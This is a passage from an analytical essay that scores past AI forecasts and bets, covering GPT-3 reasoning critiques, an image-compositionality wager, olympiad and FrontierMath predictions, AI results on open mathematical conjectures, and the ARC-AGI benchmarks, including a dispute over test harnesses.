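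They also ran most prompts at two settings, one that always picks the likeliest continuation and one that allows some randomness. For the prompt about the table and the door, the first setting produced a continuation in which the door is sawn in half. The second produced one in which the table has to be taken apart, which they marked as a success. For a prompt about stirring lemonade with a cigarette, the first setting gave an acceptable story about a cigarette butt stuck in the glass, but the second failed by drifting into the history of a cremation association. The magazine article prints the failure in each case. It links to the full list, so the successes weren't concealed, but someone who read only the article would think GPT-3 worse than it was. The mixed results support their complaint that nobody could tell in advance which wording would work, but fit less well with the claim in the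 article's subtitle that GPT-3 "has no idea what it's talking about".

Alexander's retest has problems too. He graded it himself, and he assumed that the newer model did better because it was bigger. Marcus, in his reply, calls the model InstructGPT, a version of GPT-3 that OpenAI had trained further on human feedback. If so, the improvement may have had little to do with size.

In *Somewhat Contra Marcus On AI Scaling* (2022), Alexander also tested the premise that a child wouldn't make these errors by putting the same questions to a five-year-old, who scored 73% to GPT-3's 63%. Those scores are consistent with 15 questions, of which the child got 11 right and the model nine and a half. One child proves very little, but if only adults can reliably answer such questions, failing them is weaker evidence that GPT-3 has no model of the world, since nobody thinks a five-year-old lacks one.

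By this stage Marcus and Alexander agreed on more than their titles suggested. Marcus offered to bet that he and Davis would find many failures within a day of getting access to GPT-4, but Alexander declined because he expected the same. Alexander thought the chance that scaling alone would be enough was close to even, and objected only to Marcus's confidence. According to Alexander's *Open Thread 228* (2022), Marcus replied that he had called GPT's failures evidence against the approach, not proof. The archive page *Gary Marcus* records the probabilities they then exchanged. Alexander gave a 40% chance that general AI would need no further change of paradigm, and Marcus gave 10%. For the narrower claim that it would need no added symbol-manipulating system of the kind Marcus favours, Alexander gave 66% and Marcus 20%. These forecasts may take a very long time to score, because someone must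 first build general AI and most people must agree that it is general.

### The bet on five pictures

Alexander's bet grew out of his attempts to design a stained-glass window with DALL-E 2, an OpenAI program that draws pictures from written descriptions. The program often included everything he described but attached details to the wrong things. When he asked for an astronaut holding a fox that wore lipstick, it put the lipstick on the astronaut. Getting such relations right is part of what researchers call compositionality, the ability to build or understand a whole from its parts. Alexander expected "a few months of future research" to solve most of these problems. A commenter called Vitor thought that truly solving them was "AI-complete", meaning as hard as building general AI, and offered to bet.

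They agreed in June 2022 on $100 and five prompts:

1. stained glass: a woman in a library, with a raven on her shoulder holding a key in its mouth;
2. oil painting: a man in a factory looking at a cat in a top hat;
3. digital art: a child crossing a desert on a llama that has a bell on its tail;
4. 3D render: an astronaut in space holding a fox that wears lipstick;
5. pixel art: a farmer in a cathedral holding a red basketball.

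On 1 June 2025 they would give these prompts to the best available image model, which Alexander would choose, and generate ten pictures for each. He would win if, on at least three prompts, at least one of the ten pictures was correct in every detail. Gwern, who had already written enthusiastically about what larger models could do, would settle any dispute, though this didn't affect the outcome.

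These are good resolution criteria, but they are easier to meet than they look. A model that draws each scene correctly one time in ten has a 65% chance of getting at least one correct picture out of ten (1 − 0.9¹⁰). It has about a 77% chance of doing so on three or more of the five prompts, which would have won Alexander the bet.

Alexander claimed victory in September 2022, after a Google employee ran the prompts on Google's unreleased model Imagen. The archive page *Google Imagen* quotes him: "Imagen got 3/5 and so I would say it wins the bet." Imagen did not generate people, so he had replaced them with robots. Readers objected that the pictures weren't right. Edwin Chen, who ran the data-labelling company Surge, asked his team to grade them, and they passed only the cat. The bell on the llama's tail looked more like a globe, the robot didn't look much like a farmer, and the basketball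 was closer to orange than red. Alexander withdrew the claim and agreed to wait.

Alexander's *Now I Really Won That AI Bet* (2025) gives most of the later results. A forum post, *Checking in on Scott's composition image bet with Imagen 3*, offers a more generous interpretation of one of them.

| Test | Model | Grader | Prompts passed |
|---|---|---|---|
| June 2022 | DALL-E 2 | Alexander | 0 |
| September 2022 | Imagen | Alexander | 3 |
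| September 2022 | Imagen | Chen's team | 1 |
| January 2024 | DALL-E 3 | Chen's team | 2 |
| December 2024 | Imagen 3 | Forum poster | 4 |
| December 2024 | Imagen 3 | Alexander | 3 |
| June 2025 | GPT-4o | Alexander and Gwern | 5 |

Even under the standard "correct in every particular", two people judging the same pictures differed by one or two prompts on how many were right. Such differences did not affect the result in 2025. Alexander reports that GPT-4o got all five prompts right on the first try, and Gwern agreed that Alexander had won. Gwern counted the basketball as red because the whole picture had a yellow tint.

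Vitor conceded, but complained that Alexander had adjusted the terms to suit the models' limitations, and had claimed victory, taken it back and claimed it again, all without consulting him. Alexander admitted this and apologised in *Open Thread 390* (2025). That admission also casts doubt on the claim in his victory post that "we agreed" to let robots stand in for people.

Alexander won the bet, but his original forecast that the problems would go away in months was too optimistic. By Chen's grading, no model had passed after a year and a half. Users of a prediction market were also too optimistic, giving a 62% chance that Chen would declare the bet won by the end of 2023. Like Hofstadter's claim about chess, Vitor's was that machines would need something close to general AI to do the task, not that they would never do it. If GPT-4o isn't general AI, and if five prompts are a fair sample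 of the problem, he was wrong. Marcus disputed that the five prompts were a fair sample.

### Did the models learn the answers?

When people publish a prompt, later models may train on it, or on discussions that include the right answer. A company can also pay contractors to write examples of the kind its last model got wrong. Either way the prompt stops being a fair test, a problem known as contamination. Marcus (2022) raised a related worry about the early claim in *Did GoogleAI Just Snooker One of Silicon Valley’s Sharpest Minds*, comparing Imagen to Clever Hans, a horse that seemed to do arithmetic in 1904 but stamped its foot until it sensed its trainer tense up. Alexander replied that Google had not tricked anyone, since he had begged for someone to run his prompts, but he accepted that five examples justify only limited confidence.

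For the text questions, there is some evidence both that OpenAI repaired individual answers and that it didn't. The blog post *Is Open AI cooking the books on GPT-3* (2022) describes a question about a meaningless correlation involving Donald Trump's tweets. GPT-3 had at first invented a different explanation each time, involving corn, krill and the oil price. When the blogger asked again in March 2022, it gave the same sensible reply every time: "There is no known reason for this correlation." That looks like a repair, although a setting that always picks the likeliest words would also produce identical replies. Alexander checked for repairs in his own retest by asking a similar question alongside each of Marcus's, and concluded that OpenAI hadn't added the published examples by hand. His check can't exclude a company training on whole families of questions, though at some point such training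 is the same as teaching the skill.

In *Scott Alexander's Misleading Victory Lap* (2025), Marcus accepted that Alexander had won the bet but called it stupid because, he said, generative AI can memorize anything. He objected most to the opening sentence of Alexander's victory post, which described the bet as being about whether AI would "master image compositionality". Marcus was right about that, since Alexander himself had written in 2022 that he didn't want to claim Imagen had fully mastered it.

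Marcus then tried new prompts, including one that asked GPT-4o to draw five figures in a set order across a stage: a person with one arm, a dog with five legs, a bear with three heads, a child holding a donkey, and a doctor holding a bicycle without wheels. GPT-4o failed four times in a row. In one picture, the man had both arms, the bear had two heads and the bicycle had a wheel. Marcus says he found half a dozen clear failures in less than an hour.

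This doesn't show that contamination explains the bet, because his prompt is harder than Alexander's as well as newer. A fair test would use new prompts of the same difficulty. Marcus reports one that comes close, which GPT-4o drew correctly: a scientist in a nightclub holding a blue frisbee with a red basketball on top. Alexander pointed to others. This evidence is informal, but it suggests that the model's skill extended beyond the five published prompts.

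Marcus's prompt may have been too long. Alexander favours a similar explanation for why GPT-4o could not quite draw a fox in lipstick with a basketball under one arm, a newspaper with a particular headline, and a raven on its shoulder with a key in its mouth. He compares this to a person trying to remember a long instruction after hearing it once, though he admits that the model has access to the prompt the whole time.

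Rough arithmetic suggests that length isn't the whole explanation. If each of the five bet prompts has about five details, a model must get each detail right about 97% of the time to have even a 50% chance of drawing all five pictures correctly on the first try (0.973²⁵ ≈ 0.5). If Marcus's prompt has about ten details, the same model should draw his scene correctly about 76% of the time and would fail four times in a row only about 0.3% of the time. His details must therefore have been harder individually, which is plausible because pictures of five-legged dogs and three-headed bears are rare. Users noticed a similar problem when they asked GPT-4o for a watch showing a particular time and it set the hands to ten past ten, as watch advertisements usually do.

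The models did best where examples were plentiful and made their strangest errors where examples were scarce, which fits part of what the critics said in 2020. But the critics also expected the gap between familiar and unfamiliar cases to stay about as wide. GPT-4o counts against that, because it drew a fox in lipstick, an unusual subject that DALL-E 2 could not draw.

### What would count as running out of errors

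In 2022, Pinker, a psychologist who shares many of Marcus's views about the mind, was asked whether each new GPT would avoid the last one's blunders. He said "Perhaps, though I doubt it", because enormous training sets could at best compensate for the lack of a world model. His doubt looks wrong for the published examples. He also said that even if new models did avoid the blunders, it would not show that they were approaching general intelligence. That claim doesn't depend on the examples, and he made it in advance, so it was not an excuse invented later.

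Marcus has kept looking for new failures. In 2025 his *When billion-dollar AIs break down over puzzles a child can do* used research by Apple to argue that models that reason at length before answering still couldn't reason reliably. But a critic who reports only failures leaves out how hard they were to find, which would best distinguish between the two predictions. In 2020 Marcus and Davis kept no record of the prompts they discarded. In 2025 Marcus gave the time he spent, which is better, but not how many prompts GPT-4o passed. If the scaling hypothesis is right, the number of prompts a model passes before it fails should climb with each generation, and the failures should need stranger and longer prompts. The move from counting three trophies to counting a bear's three heads in a crowded picture looks like progress of that kind, but it compares a text model with an image model, and nobody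 has measured whether failures have become harder to find.

GPT-4o is several generations old, and judging by what happened to the earlier lists, newer models probably handle most of the pictures it got wrong. But Marcus's July 2025 forecast is about new examples. He predicted that counterexamples to compositionality would still be easy to find at the end of 2027, because of limitations inherent in language models. He gave no probability and didn't define "easy".

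Alexander's forecasts are easier to score. In 2022 he gave a 66% chance that before 2030 a language model would make few or no embarrassing errors in practical reasoning, and suggested beating a ten-year-old as the test. In a set of five-year forecasts from early 2023, he gave a 30% chance that Marcus could still defeat the best language models. Marcus would have to find at least three fairly normal situations that a human teenager would get right but in which the models made ridiculous errors more than half the time.

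## Mathematics, from school contests to research, 2021 to 2026

Forecasts about mathematics are some of the easiest in AI to check, although their wording has still caused trouble. Critics wrote the questions about trophies and cookies themselves, and graders argued about whether a robot in a cathedral counted as a farmer. Mathematics avoids most of these problems because other people set the questions, usually for human beings, and a proof either works or has a gap that an expert can point to.

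### Two forecasts for the olympiad

The International Mathematical Olympiad (IMO) is an annual contest for school students. Contestants attempt six problems, each worth up to 7 points, in two sessions of four and a half hours on separate days. The goal of the IMO Grand Challenge is to build an AI that can win a gold medal.

In November 2021 Paul Christiano and Eliezer Yudkowsky, who both work on the risks of advanced AI, were looking for a prediction they disagreed about. Christiano expected AI to advance fairly smoothly, while Yudkowsky thought sudden jumps were more likely and the future harder to predict. Yudkowsky wrote that he wouldn't be surprised if an AI met the olympiad challenge in 2024. Christiano initially put the chance of that at about 1%, and the chance by the end of 2025 at less than 4%. The Metaculus forecast for 2025 was about 8%, and Yudkowsky's was twice that. Christiano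 then looked through ten years of olympiad papers, found that solving four of the six problems was enough for gold more often than he remembered, and raised his estimate.

Christiano set down both forecasts in *IMO challenge bet with Eliezer* (2022). He gave an 8% chance of an AI winning a gold medal at any of the contests from 2022 to 2025, and a 4% chance that, at one of those contests, "an AI built before the IMO is able to solve the single hardest problem". Since nobody knows in advance which problem will be hardest, he chose problem 6, unless it was geometry, or it was algebra and problem 3 was combinatorics (the mathematics of counting and arranging things). In either case, problem 3 would count instead. Yudkowsky forecast "a >16% probability of the technical capability existing by end of 2025" and gave no figure for the hardest problem. Christiano invited him to go higher than 16%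 on gold, so that he could earn more credit if he was right. Yudkowsky didn't, and Christiano treated his forecast as exactly 16%.

Yudkowsky and Christiano were predicting slightly different events. A system built in October 2025 that solved that July's paper would fit Yudkowsky's wording but not Christiano's. Christiano pointed this out shortly before the 2025 results, in a comment on the Manifold market *Will an AI get gold on any International Math Olympiad*, and listed his conditions for conceding. The AI had to exist before 15 July and finish each day's problems in four and a half hours. It would get no partial credit, and a company couldn't make a hundred attempts and report the best one. He would accept the company's own grading if it looked defensible. Traders had also argued about whether a newer model could win by solving the 2024 paper, and he told them that only the 2025 contest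 now counted.

### Thirty-five points

In July 2025 OpenAI and Google each announced that an experimental language model had solved five of the six problems at that year's International Mathematical Olympiad. According to a forum comment titled *LLM Gold on the IMO was predictable using METR HCAST extrapolation*, this earned 35 of 42 points, exactly the cutoff for gold. *OpenAI's gold medal performance on the International Math Olympiad* (Willison, 2025) quotes an OpenAI researcher as saying that the company's model worked in two sessions of four and a half hours, without tools or internet access, and wrote its proofs in ordinary language. Christiano confirmed that the result qualified, and the market resolved to yes.

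Neither model solved problem 6, so Christiano's other forecast held. It had come closest to failing a year earlier, when AlphaProof, a Google DeepMind system, solved problem 6 of the 2024 contest. But that problem was algebra and problem 3 was combinatorics, so under his rule the hardest problem was problem 3, which AlphaProof did not solve. Ajeya Cotra, who researches AI forecasting, reported on her blog Planned Obsolescence (2026) that multiple AI systems scored a perfect 42 at the July 2026 contest, which required solving every problem, including the hardest.

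The gold medal depended partly on luck. Before the contest, *What will the IMO tell us about AI math capabilities*, from Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks AI progress, had called medals "a fickle metric" because the cutoff depends only on how well the human contestants do. If the cutoff had been 36, the same five solutions would have earned silver and Christiano would have been right about both. Afterwards, Epoch AI's *We didn’t learn much from the IMO* (2025) argued that the medal showed little about how far the models had advanced, because the five solved problems were no harder than ones AI systems could already do and the sixth was much harder than anything a system had solved.

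One reader of Christiano's 2022 post had foreseen a result of this kind. He had served on the jury of the Romanian Master of Mathematics and thought Christiano's two percentages were too close together. He wrote that a dedicated AI might score 35 points on the 2015 exam and still be far from solving problem 6. However, he expected it to use special-purpose solvers for geometry and equations, whereas the 2025 systems were language models.

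### What the medal says about the forecasters

Yudkowsky thought an AI gold medal twice as likely as Christiano did, so the likelihood ratio is two. Christiano had said in advance that a gold medal would earn Yudkowsky "1 bit of epistemic credit", which is the same ratio on a logarithmic scale. Someone who had trusted them equally should now trust Yudkowsky twice as much, but someone who had trusted Christiano three times as much should still favour Christiano by three to two. Starting from even odds, Yudkowsky would need seven wins like this in a row to pass a hundred to one. If no AI had won gold, the odds would have moved towards Christiano by a factor of only 1.1 (0.92 ÷ 0.84).

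Even updating by a factor of two may be too much. A commenter objected that neither man had spent much effort on the question, and Christiano largely agreed that it would be reasonable not to update much.

Christiano and Yudkowsky both thought a gold medal unlikely, and both score badly. Christiano's Brier score is 0.85 and Yudkowsky's is 0.71, while a forecast of 50% would have scored 0.25. In early 2022, when the Manifold market was new, one trader pushed its price down from 58% to 40% and considered that a bargain. Even at 40%, the market gave the medal two and a half times Yudkowsky's probability, so the result favours the market over Yudkowsky by more than it favours Yudkowsky over Christiano. The market's price supports few conclusions, though, because one trader could move it that far with play money.

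Christiano had also written that a gold medal might raise his probability of transformative AI by 2040 from 25% to 40%, which doubles the odds. By his reckoning, then, the medal was about as informative about the future of AI as about whose judgement to trust.

He had been at the olympiad himself in 2008, and just before the 2025 contest he described his early pessimism as a "classic case of overestimating difficulty for tasks in your domain". He had thought that a more traditional theorem-proving program might get lucky with an easy paper, and that language models were very unlikely to solve hard combinatorics problems. He attributed only part of his error to misjudging the problems, because public progress in mathematics had also been near the 90th percentile of what he expected.

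The forum commenter who gives the cutoff argues that anyone could have predicted the medal. The commenter starts with 20 minutes, the length of task that OpenAI's model o3 could usually complete, and doubles it every three months for nine months. This gives 160 minutes, more than the 90 that contestants have per problem. But the commenter chose the doubling time after seeing the medal result, and someone objected to this in a reply.

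### A bet on seven conditions

In April 2022 a forum post claimed a better than 30% chance that AI systems would reach extremely dangerous capabilities in three to seven years. Matthew Barnett, who wrote the Metaculus question about Kurzweil's bet, and his colleague Tamay Besiroglu thought this was greatly overstated. In *A concrete bet offer to those with short AGI timelines*, they listed seven conditions and offered to bet at even odds that no more than one would come true by 1 January 2026. They also offered a second bet, running to 2030, in which the other side had to stake three times as much as they did.

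About a year later Barnett went back through the list and criticised almost all of it.

| Condition | Barnett's later view |
|---|---|
| Over 80% on every subject in MMLU, a multiple-choice exam | Too easy, since guessing gets 25% and the trend pointed above 90% |
| A training run with more than 10³⁰ operations, or on hardware costing $1 billion | The existing trend would easily get there |
| Over 90% on MATH, a set of school contest problems, with no calculator | About 80% of the problems needed only routine methods |
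| Over 80% of the competition-level problems in APPS, a programming test, at the first attempt | Incorrect programs could pass the tests |
| Olympiad gold, on Christiano's criteria | Christiano may have exaggerated the difficulty |
| A robot that washes and puts away dishes reliably at close to human speed | Probably still a good bet |
| Tesla's self-driving software makes under one major mistake per 100,000 miles | The distance is not very long, and the technology was already quite good |

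Two people accepted. Tomás B. put $500 against their $500 on the 2026 version, and Nathan Helm-Burger put $1,500 against their $500 on the 2030 version. Barnett thought from the start that he would probably lose the 2030 bet, but the odds made it worth taking.

The even-odds bet was more generous to the other side than it looks, because Barnett and Besiroglu would lose if any two of the seven conditions came true. If each condition has the same chance p of coming true, independently of the others, the chance that at most one does is (1 − p)⁷ + 7p(1 − p)⁶. That falls to a half when p is only about 23%, so they could have been more likely to lose than win even if they thought each condition quite unlikely. In practice, one advance in AI could meet several conditions together, which would usually raise their chance of winning, but they still had little room for error.

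Barnett's confidence fell within months. After a jump in scores on MATH in 2022, he downloaded the problems for the first time and found some that an ordinary algebra program could solve. The earlier record of 6.9%, which had made the test look hard, came from a version of GPT-2. Forecasters in a separate contest had also underestimated progress on MATH. Barnett put his chance of winning the 2026 bet at about 50%. On the Manifold market *Will Matthew and Tamay win their bet on longer AI timelines*, he later explained that his timelines had been too long, and that he hadn't noticed he would lose if existing trends continued. He conceded in March 2023, nearly three years early, Besiroglu conceded that December, and both paid.

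They conceded because they expected to lose, so nobody had to settle every condition at the deadline. The olympiad medals of July 2025 met one condition, and meeting a second would have lost them the bet. MATH is the most likely candidate, since a model that can prove five olympiad problems without tools should solve most school contest problems easily. The olympiad condition also doesn't separately test their judgement, because they took both the condition and the view of its difficulty from Christiano.

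The bet may not have tested the claim it was meant to answer. One commenter pointed out that someone who gives dangerous AI a 30% chance doesn't have to accept an even bet on a related event. Barnett replied that his conditions fell well short of general AI, so a believer ought to give them a much higher chance than 30%. After conceding, he said that over the previous two years his median date for AI that scores very highly on college exams had moved from about 2030 to 2025, and his date for AI that radically transforms human life from about 2070 to 2047. He had already said when he took the bets that he saw a huge gap between good benchmark scores and large economic effects, which makes the distinction harder to dismiss as an excuse for losing.

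### FrontierMath

In November 2024 Epoch AI published FrontierMath, a much harder benchmark than MATH, and the best models at the time solved about 2% of its problems. On 13 December Cotra registered forecasts for several benchmarks in a public survey. About a week later OpenAI announced that o3 had reached about 24% on FrontierMath. In her review on Planned Obsolescence, Cotra found that she had overestimated progress by the end of 2025 on nearly all the other benchmarks in the survey. She still finished third out of 421 forecasters, according to Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress*. She expected a score of 80 to 85% on FrontierMath's original problems at the end of 2026.

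In the summer of 2025 Epoch AI added a harder set of problems, Tier 4, to FrontierMath, and the best model at first scored about 5% on it. In September 2026 the Chinese technology outlet QbitAI reported that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra had scored 97.6%. The two scores come from different versions of the test, because Epoch AI had found errors in 42% of all FrontierMath problems and by June 2026 had replaced the original 50 Tier 4 problems with a corrected set of 43.

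The errors can't explain most of the improvement. Even if 42% of the Tier 4 problems were faulty too, and the early models had been wrongly marked down on every one of them, their corrected scores would still have been below 50%. But the errors could easily have decided a bet. Someone who predicted in 2025 that a model would soon score 90% on the original problems might have had no chance of winning, however good the models became.

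### Results in research mathematics

In 2026 AI systems began to settle questions that professional mathematicians had left open for decades. The best-documented case is the Jacobian conjecture, which Ott-Heinrich Keller posed in 1939. It concerns maps that use polynomials to turn one list of numbers into another. A map's Jacobian determinant measures how the map stretches space around each point. Keller conjectured that if this determinant is the same nonzero number everywhere, another polynomial map will undo the original. For example, the map that sends (x, y) to (x + y², y) has determinant 1 everywhere, and the map that sends (u, v) to (u − v², v) undoes it.

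On 19 July 2026 Levent Alpöge, who works at the AI company Anthropic, announced a counterexample that an AI model had found. Roytburg (2026), in *Mathematicians grapple with a ‘very rapid and very unsettling change’*, reports that the counterexample is a map whose determinant is −2 everywhere but which sends three different points to the same point. The map therefore has no inverse, because an inverse would have to send one point back to three.

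A counterexample like this is much easier to check than to find. A mathematician can work out the determinant, confirm that everything except −2 cancels, and substitute the three points. The mathematician Kevin Buzzard said that by the next morning someone had also checked the result in Lean, a language for writing proofs so that a computer can verify each step. Akhil Mathew, who had suggested the problem to Alpöge, agreed that one can check the counterexample but wished someone could "tell a story" about why it works.

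Alberto, who writes the newsletter The Algorithmic Bridge, put together a chronology of the other results. In May, an internal OpenAI model disproved a conjecture that Paul Erdős had made in 1946 about how often the same distance can occur among n points in a plane. Mathematicians examined this result and published remarks alongside it. For several later results the chronology gives only the announcement:

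- a proof on 10 July of the cycle double cover conjecture, a 50-year-old problem about networks;
- disproofs of the Dinitz-Garg-Goemans conjecture on 23 July and the Maxwell conjecture on 30 July;
- ten results that OpenAI published on 1 August from an unreleased version of Astra.

These results carry less weight than the Jacobian result until mathematicians or a proof checker have confirmed them. Some may already have passed, since Cotra wrote in August that formal proof checkers had verified AI answers to more than a dozen open questions, though her list came from one of OpenAI's own models. A proof checker such as Lean also confirms only that a proof establishes the statement someone typed in, so a person still has to check that the statement matches the original conjecture.

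Four of the five conjectures that Alberto dates between May and July were disproved. This fits Buzzard's view that AI still couldn't write a delicate 150-page proof without covering the gaps with plausible filler. OpenAI's Noam Brown said that Astra had also tried other major problems without success. Knowing how many would help, because a list of successes that omits failures has the same weakness as Marcus and Davis's list of failures, which discarded successes.

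In January, four months before the Erdős result, the mathematician Daniel Litt put the ability of models at "about the level of a contest problem". Alberto calls this view obsolete. But Litt was describing the models of the time, so counting his remark as a failed prediction would repeat the mistake that Dreyfus's opponents made when they quoted him on chess.

### Cotra's ten forecasts

In January 2026 Cotra named ten tasks that she was fairly sure AI could not yet do, two in each of five categories. She gave AI about an 80% chance of being able to do the easier task in each category by the end of the year, and about a 20% chance for the harder one. She scored these forecasts early, on 13 August.

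| Category | Easier task (80%) | Status | Harder task (20%) | Status |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Playing games | Play Pokémon as well as a ten-year-old | Done | Match a top player at Slay the Spire 2 | Not done |
| Logistics | Organise a child's birthday party | Unclear | Organise a wedding for 100 guests | Far from done |
| Video | Make a coherent four-minute film | Close | Make a ten-minute film of festival standard | Not done |
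| Game design | Make a passable two-hour visual novel | Probably done | Make an excellent ten-hour text game | Not done |
| Mathematics | Solve the hardest 2026 olympiad problem | Done | Write a paper fit for a top journal or conference | Ambiguous |

Cotra felt that AI was reaching these milestones 30 to 50% faster than she had predicted. The table doesn't clearly support that. Her probabilities imply about five completed tasks by December, or about three by mid-August at a steady pace. AI had completed between two and five by then, depending on how one counts the doubtful cases. Her impression may come mostly from mathematics, which she thought was well ahead of her forecast. She also had two AI models do much of the scoring, although she overruled them in places.

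Her forecast about writing a paper is the hardest to score. In January she worded it as "From scratch, write a paper that could get published" in a top mathematics or theoretical computer science journal or conference. When AI started solving the open problems that summer, she decided that it had done this too. But several people told her that AI agents couldn't explain their research well enough to write the paper on their own. She then called the forecast ambiguous but "beaten in spirit", because in January she had mostly been thinking about the mathematics.

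The sentence Cotra published says "write a paper", so the objectors have the better reading. Critics sometimes use the same defence, as when Davis called Hofstadter's disproved claim about chess "profoundly right", and it is no stronger here. Cotra's reading would worsen her own score, though, because her Brier score on that question would be 0.64 if the task counted as done and 0.04 if it stays undone. She could have avoided the problem by asking separately whether an AI would find a result worthy of a top journal and whether a journal would accept a paper that no human had edited. By August the answer to the first question was probably yes. She suspects the writing may still not be good enough when the forecast closes on 31 December.

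## The ARC puzzles, 2019 to 2026

The critics in the earlier cases mostly borrowed tests or made up questions one at a time. François Chollet, an AI researcher, instead designed a test around his own theory of what machines lacked, and later co-founded ARC Prize to run it. AI systems have since scored highly on all three versions of the test, and some people accuse him of moving the goalposts each time he releases a new version.

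### Intelligence as efficient learning

AI researchers usually judged systems by their performance on particular tasks, such as board games. In *On the Measure of Intelligence*, Chollet (2019) objected that developers can raise a system's skill at a task as much as they like by adding built-in knowledge or training data. He defined intelligence as the efficiency with which a system acquires new skills. Under this definition, a fair comparison of two systems has to account for what each knew at the start, how much it practised, and how far the new task differs from what it practised. Deep Blue would rate very low, because its designers supplied its knowledge of chess and it could not learn another game.

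Chollet's test, the Abstraction and Reasoning Corpus (ARC), consists of puzzles made of coloured grids. Each puzzle shows a few pairs of "before" and "after" grids that all follow the same unstated rule, which the solver has to work out and apply to a new grid. In one typical puzzle, the "before" grids contain green outlines on a black background, and in the "after" grids any area completely enclosed by green has turned yellow. Most people would see this after two or three pairs, and would realize that an outline with a gap in it stays empty. Each puzzle has its own rule, so memorizing old answers should be of little use. Chollet tried to require only knowledge that people are more or less born with, so that a model couldn't gain much from training on internet text.

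### The prediction and o3

In a 2024 interview, the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel asked Chollet why people shouldn't expect the best language model to master ARC within a year. According to the forum post *On the Dwarkesh Chollet podcast and the cruxes of scaling*, Chollet called this an empirical question, but doubted that language models alone, or any approach driven by scaling, would solve the test. He thought existing methods had reached a plateau. Afifi-Sabet reports in *Quote of the day by ARC Prize co-founder François Chollet* that he also said "OpenAI basically set back progress to AGI by five to 10 years". (AGI, artificial general intelligence, is what earlier sections call general AI.) He meant that language models had drawn funding away from better ideas. Nobody can score that claim, because we can't observe what would have happened otherwise.

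The evidence up to then supported Chollet's view. According to *Modality-Driven Search with Holistic Trace Judging for ARC-AGI-2* (2026), the best entries in the first public contest, in 2020, were mostly programs that searched through combinations of simple grid operations until they found one that reproduced the examples. Scores rose only slowly for several years. The language model GPT-3 scored 0% in 2020, and a later one, GPT-4o, scored 5% in 2024, the year ARC Prize began offering money for a solution.

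On 20 December 2024 OpenAI announced that a preview of its model o3 had scored 75.7% on puzzles that ARC Prize keeps off the internet, within a computing budget of $10,000. With 172 times as much computing it scored 87.5%. If cost rises in proportion to computing, that run cost at most about $1.7 million. OpenAI had trained o3 on ARC's public practice puzzles. Chollet, as quoted by Willison, called the result a "surprising and important step-function increase in AI capabilities" and said all intuitions about AI would have to be updated.

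Unlike GPT-4o, o3 works through a long chain of reasoning before it answers. Chollet attributed the jump to the searching and reasoning o3 does on each puzzle, not to a larger pretrained model. The scores fit this explanation fairly well, since using more computation to answer raised the result by 12 points.

Chollet's explanation may be right, but his prediction still failed. Patel had asked about the best language model within a year. o3 is a language model with further training, and most people listening to the interview would have counted it as one. Chollet was right only if "language models alone" means models that answer immediately. McCarthy was in a similar position after the Levy bet, when he complained that chess programs had progressed by the wrong method. The difference is that the method used here supported Chollet's view, even though the outcome contradicted his prediction.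 Chollet gave no probability, so the size of his error can't be measured.

### ARC-AGI-2 and ARC-AGI-3

ARC Prize now calls the original test ARC-AGI-1. Its successor, ARC-AGI-2, has the same format but harder puzzles, and allows two attempts at each. *OpenAI's o3 model scores 3% on the ARC-AGI-2 benchmark* reported that o3 scored 2.9% at medium effort in April 2025, while the average person scored about 60%. By mid-2026 GPT-5.6 Sol, another OpenAI model, was scoring over 90% on both tests, Alberto noted in *OpenAI GPT-5.6*.

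ARC-AGI-3 replaces the puzzles with small turn-based video games that come without instructions. The player has to work out what the controls do, what the goal is and how to reach it. In a game called cd82, for example, one control rotates a container and another pours paint, and the player must line up the container and dip it to copy a picture in the corner of the screen. According to The Decoder's *Even the latest AI models make three systematic reasoning errors*, Anthropic's Opus 4.7 had identified what both controls did by its sixth move but never worked out how to combine them. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 mistook a different game, about combinations of keys, for the arcade game Breakout. Chollet's theory predicts this kind of failure, in which a system has a great deal of stored knowledge and uses it in the wrong place.

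ARC-AGI-3's scoring rule penalizes trial and error. For each level, it divides the number of actions a good human player needed by the number the AI needed, then squares the result. An AI that takes twice as many actions as the human gets 25% for the level, and one that takes ten times as many gets 1%. An AI can't score above 100% by using fewer actions than the human. When the benchmark came out in March 2026, no leading model reached 1%, according to The Decoder's *ARC-AGI-3 offers $2M to any AI that matches untrained humans*.

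| Test | Date | System | Score | Conditions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ARC-AGI-1 | 2020 | GPT-3 | 0% | |
| ARC-AGI-1 | 2024 | GPT-4o | 5% | |
| ARC-AGI-1 | December 2024 | o3 preview | 75.7% | $10,000 limit |
| ARC-AGI-1 | December 2024 | o3 preview | 87.5% | 172 times the computing |
| ARC-AGI-2 | April 2025 | o3 | 2.9% | Medium effort |
| ARC-AGI-2 | 2025 | Best contest entry | 24% | Contest's private puzzles |
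| ARC-AGI-2 | Mid-2026 | GPT-5.6 Sol | Over 90% | |
| ARC-AGI-3 | March 2026 | Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview | 0.37% | Standard harness |
| ARC-AGI-3 | Mid-2026 | GPT-5.6 Sol | 7.8% | Standard harness |
| ARC-AGI-3 | July 2026 | Claude Opus 5 | 30.2% | Standard harness |
| ARC-AGI-3 | September 2026 | GPT-6 Astra | 62.7% | Standard harness |
| ARC-AGI-3 | September 2026 | GPT-6 Astra | 99.9% | Provider Adapter harness |

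### One model, two scores

GPT-6 Astra's two scores, published on the same day, differ because ARC Prize used a different harness for each. A harness is the software that connects a model to a test. On ARC-AGI-3, it shows the model each new screen, passes on the model's moves and controls how much the model can remember.

The dispute over harnesses began in July 2026 with OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026). ARC Prize's Standard harness deleted GPT-5.6 Sol's private reasoning after every move, so the model had to work out the game again from a record of its moves and some brief notes. Once the history passed 175,000 characters, the harness also began dropping the oldest part. OpenAI reran the public practice games, keeping the reasoning and summarising the old history instead of dropping it. The model's score rose from 13.3% to 38.3%,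 and it wrote about a sixth as much text.

Chollet largely accepted the complaint. The Decoder's *OpenAI claims GPT-5.6 Sol beats Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3* reports that he ruled out harnesses built for the benchmark but allowed general settings available to every customer, as long as testers report the settings and the cost. A test with Duke University supports his ban on benchmark-specific harnesses. Opus 4.6 scored 97.1% on a game for which people had built it a harness by hand, and 0% on an unfamiliar game.

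In September, ARC Prize tested Astra with two harnesses. With the Standard harness, the model carries forward only the notes it selects. The Provider Adapter harness uses OpenAI's features to preserve the model's reasoning and summarise long histories. In its launch material, OpenAI compared Astra's 99.9% with 7.8% for GPT-5.6 Sol, but these scores came from different harnesses.

| | GPT-5.6 Sol | GPT-6 Astra |
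|---|---|---|
| Standard harness | 7.8% | 62.7% |
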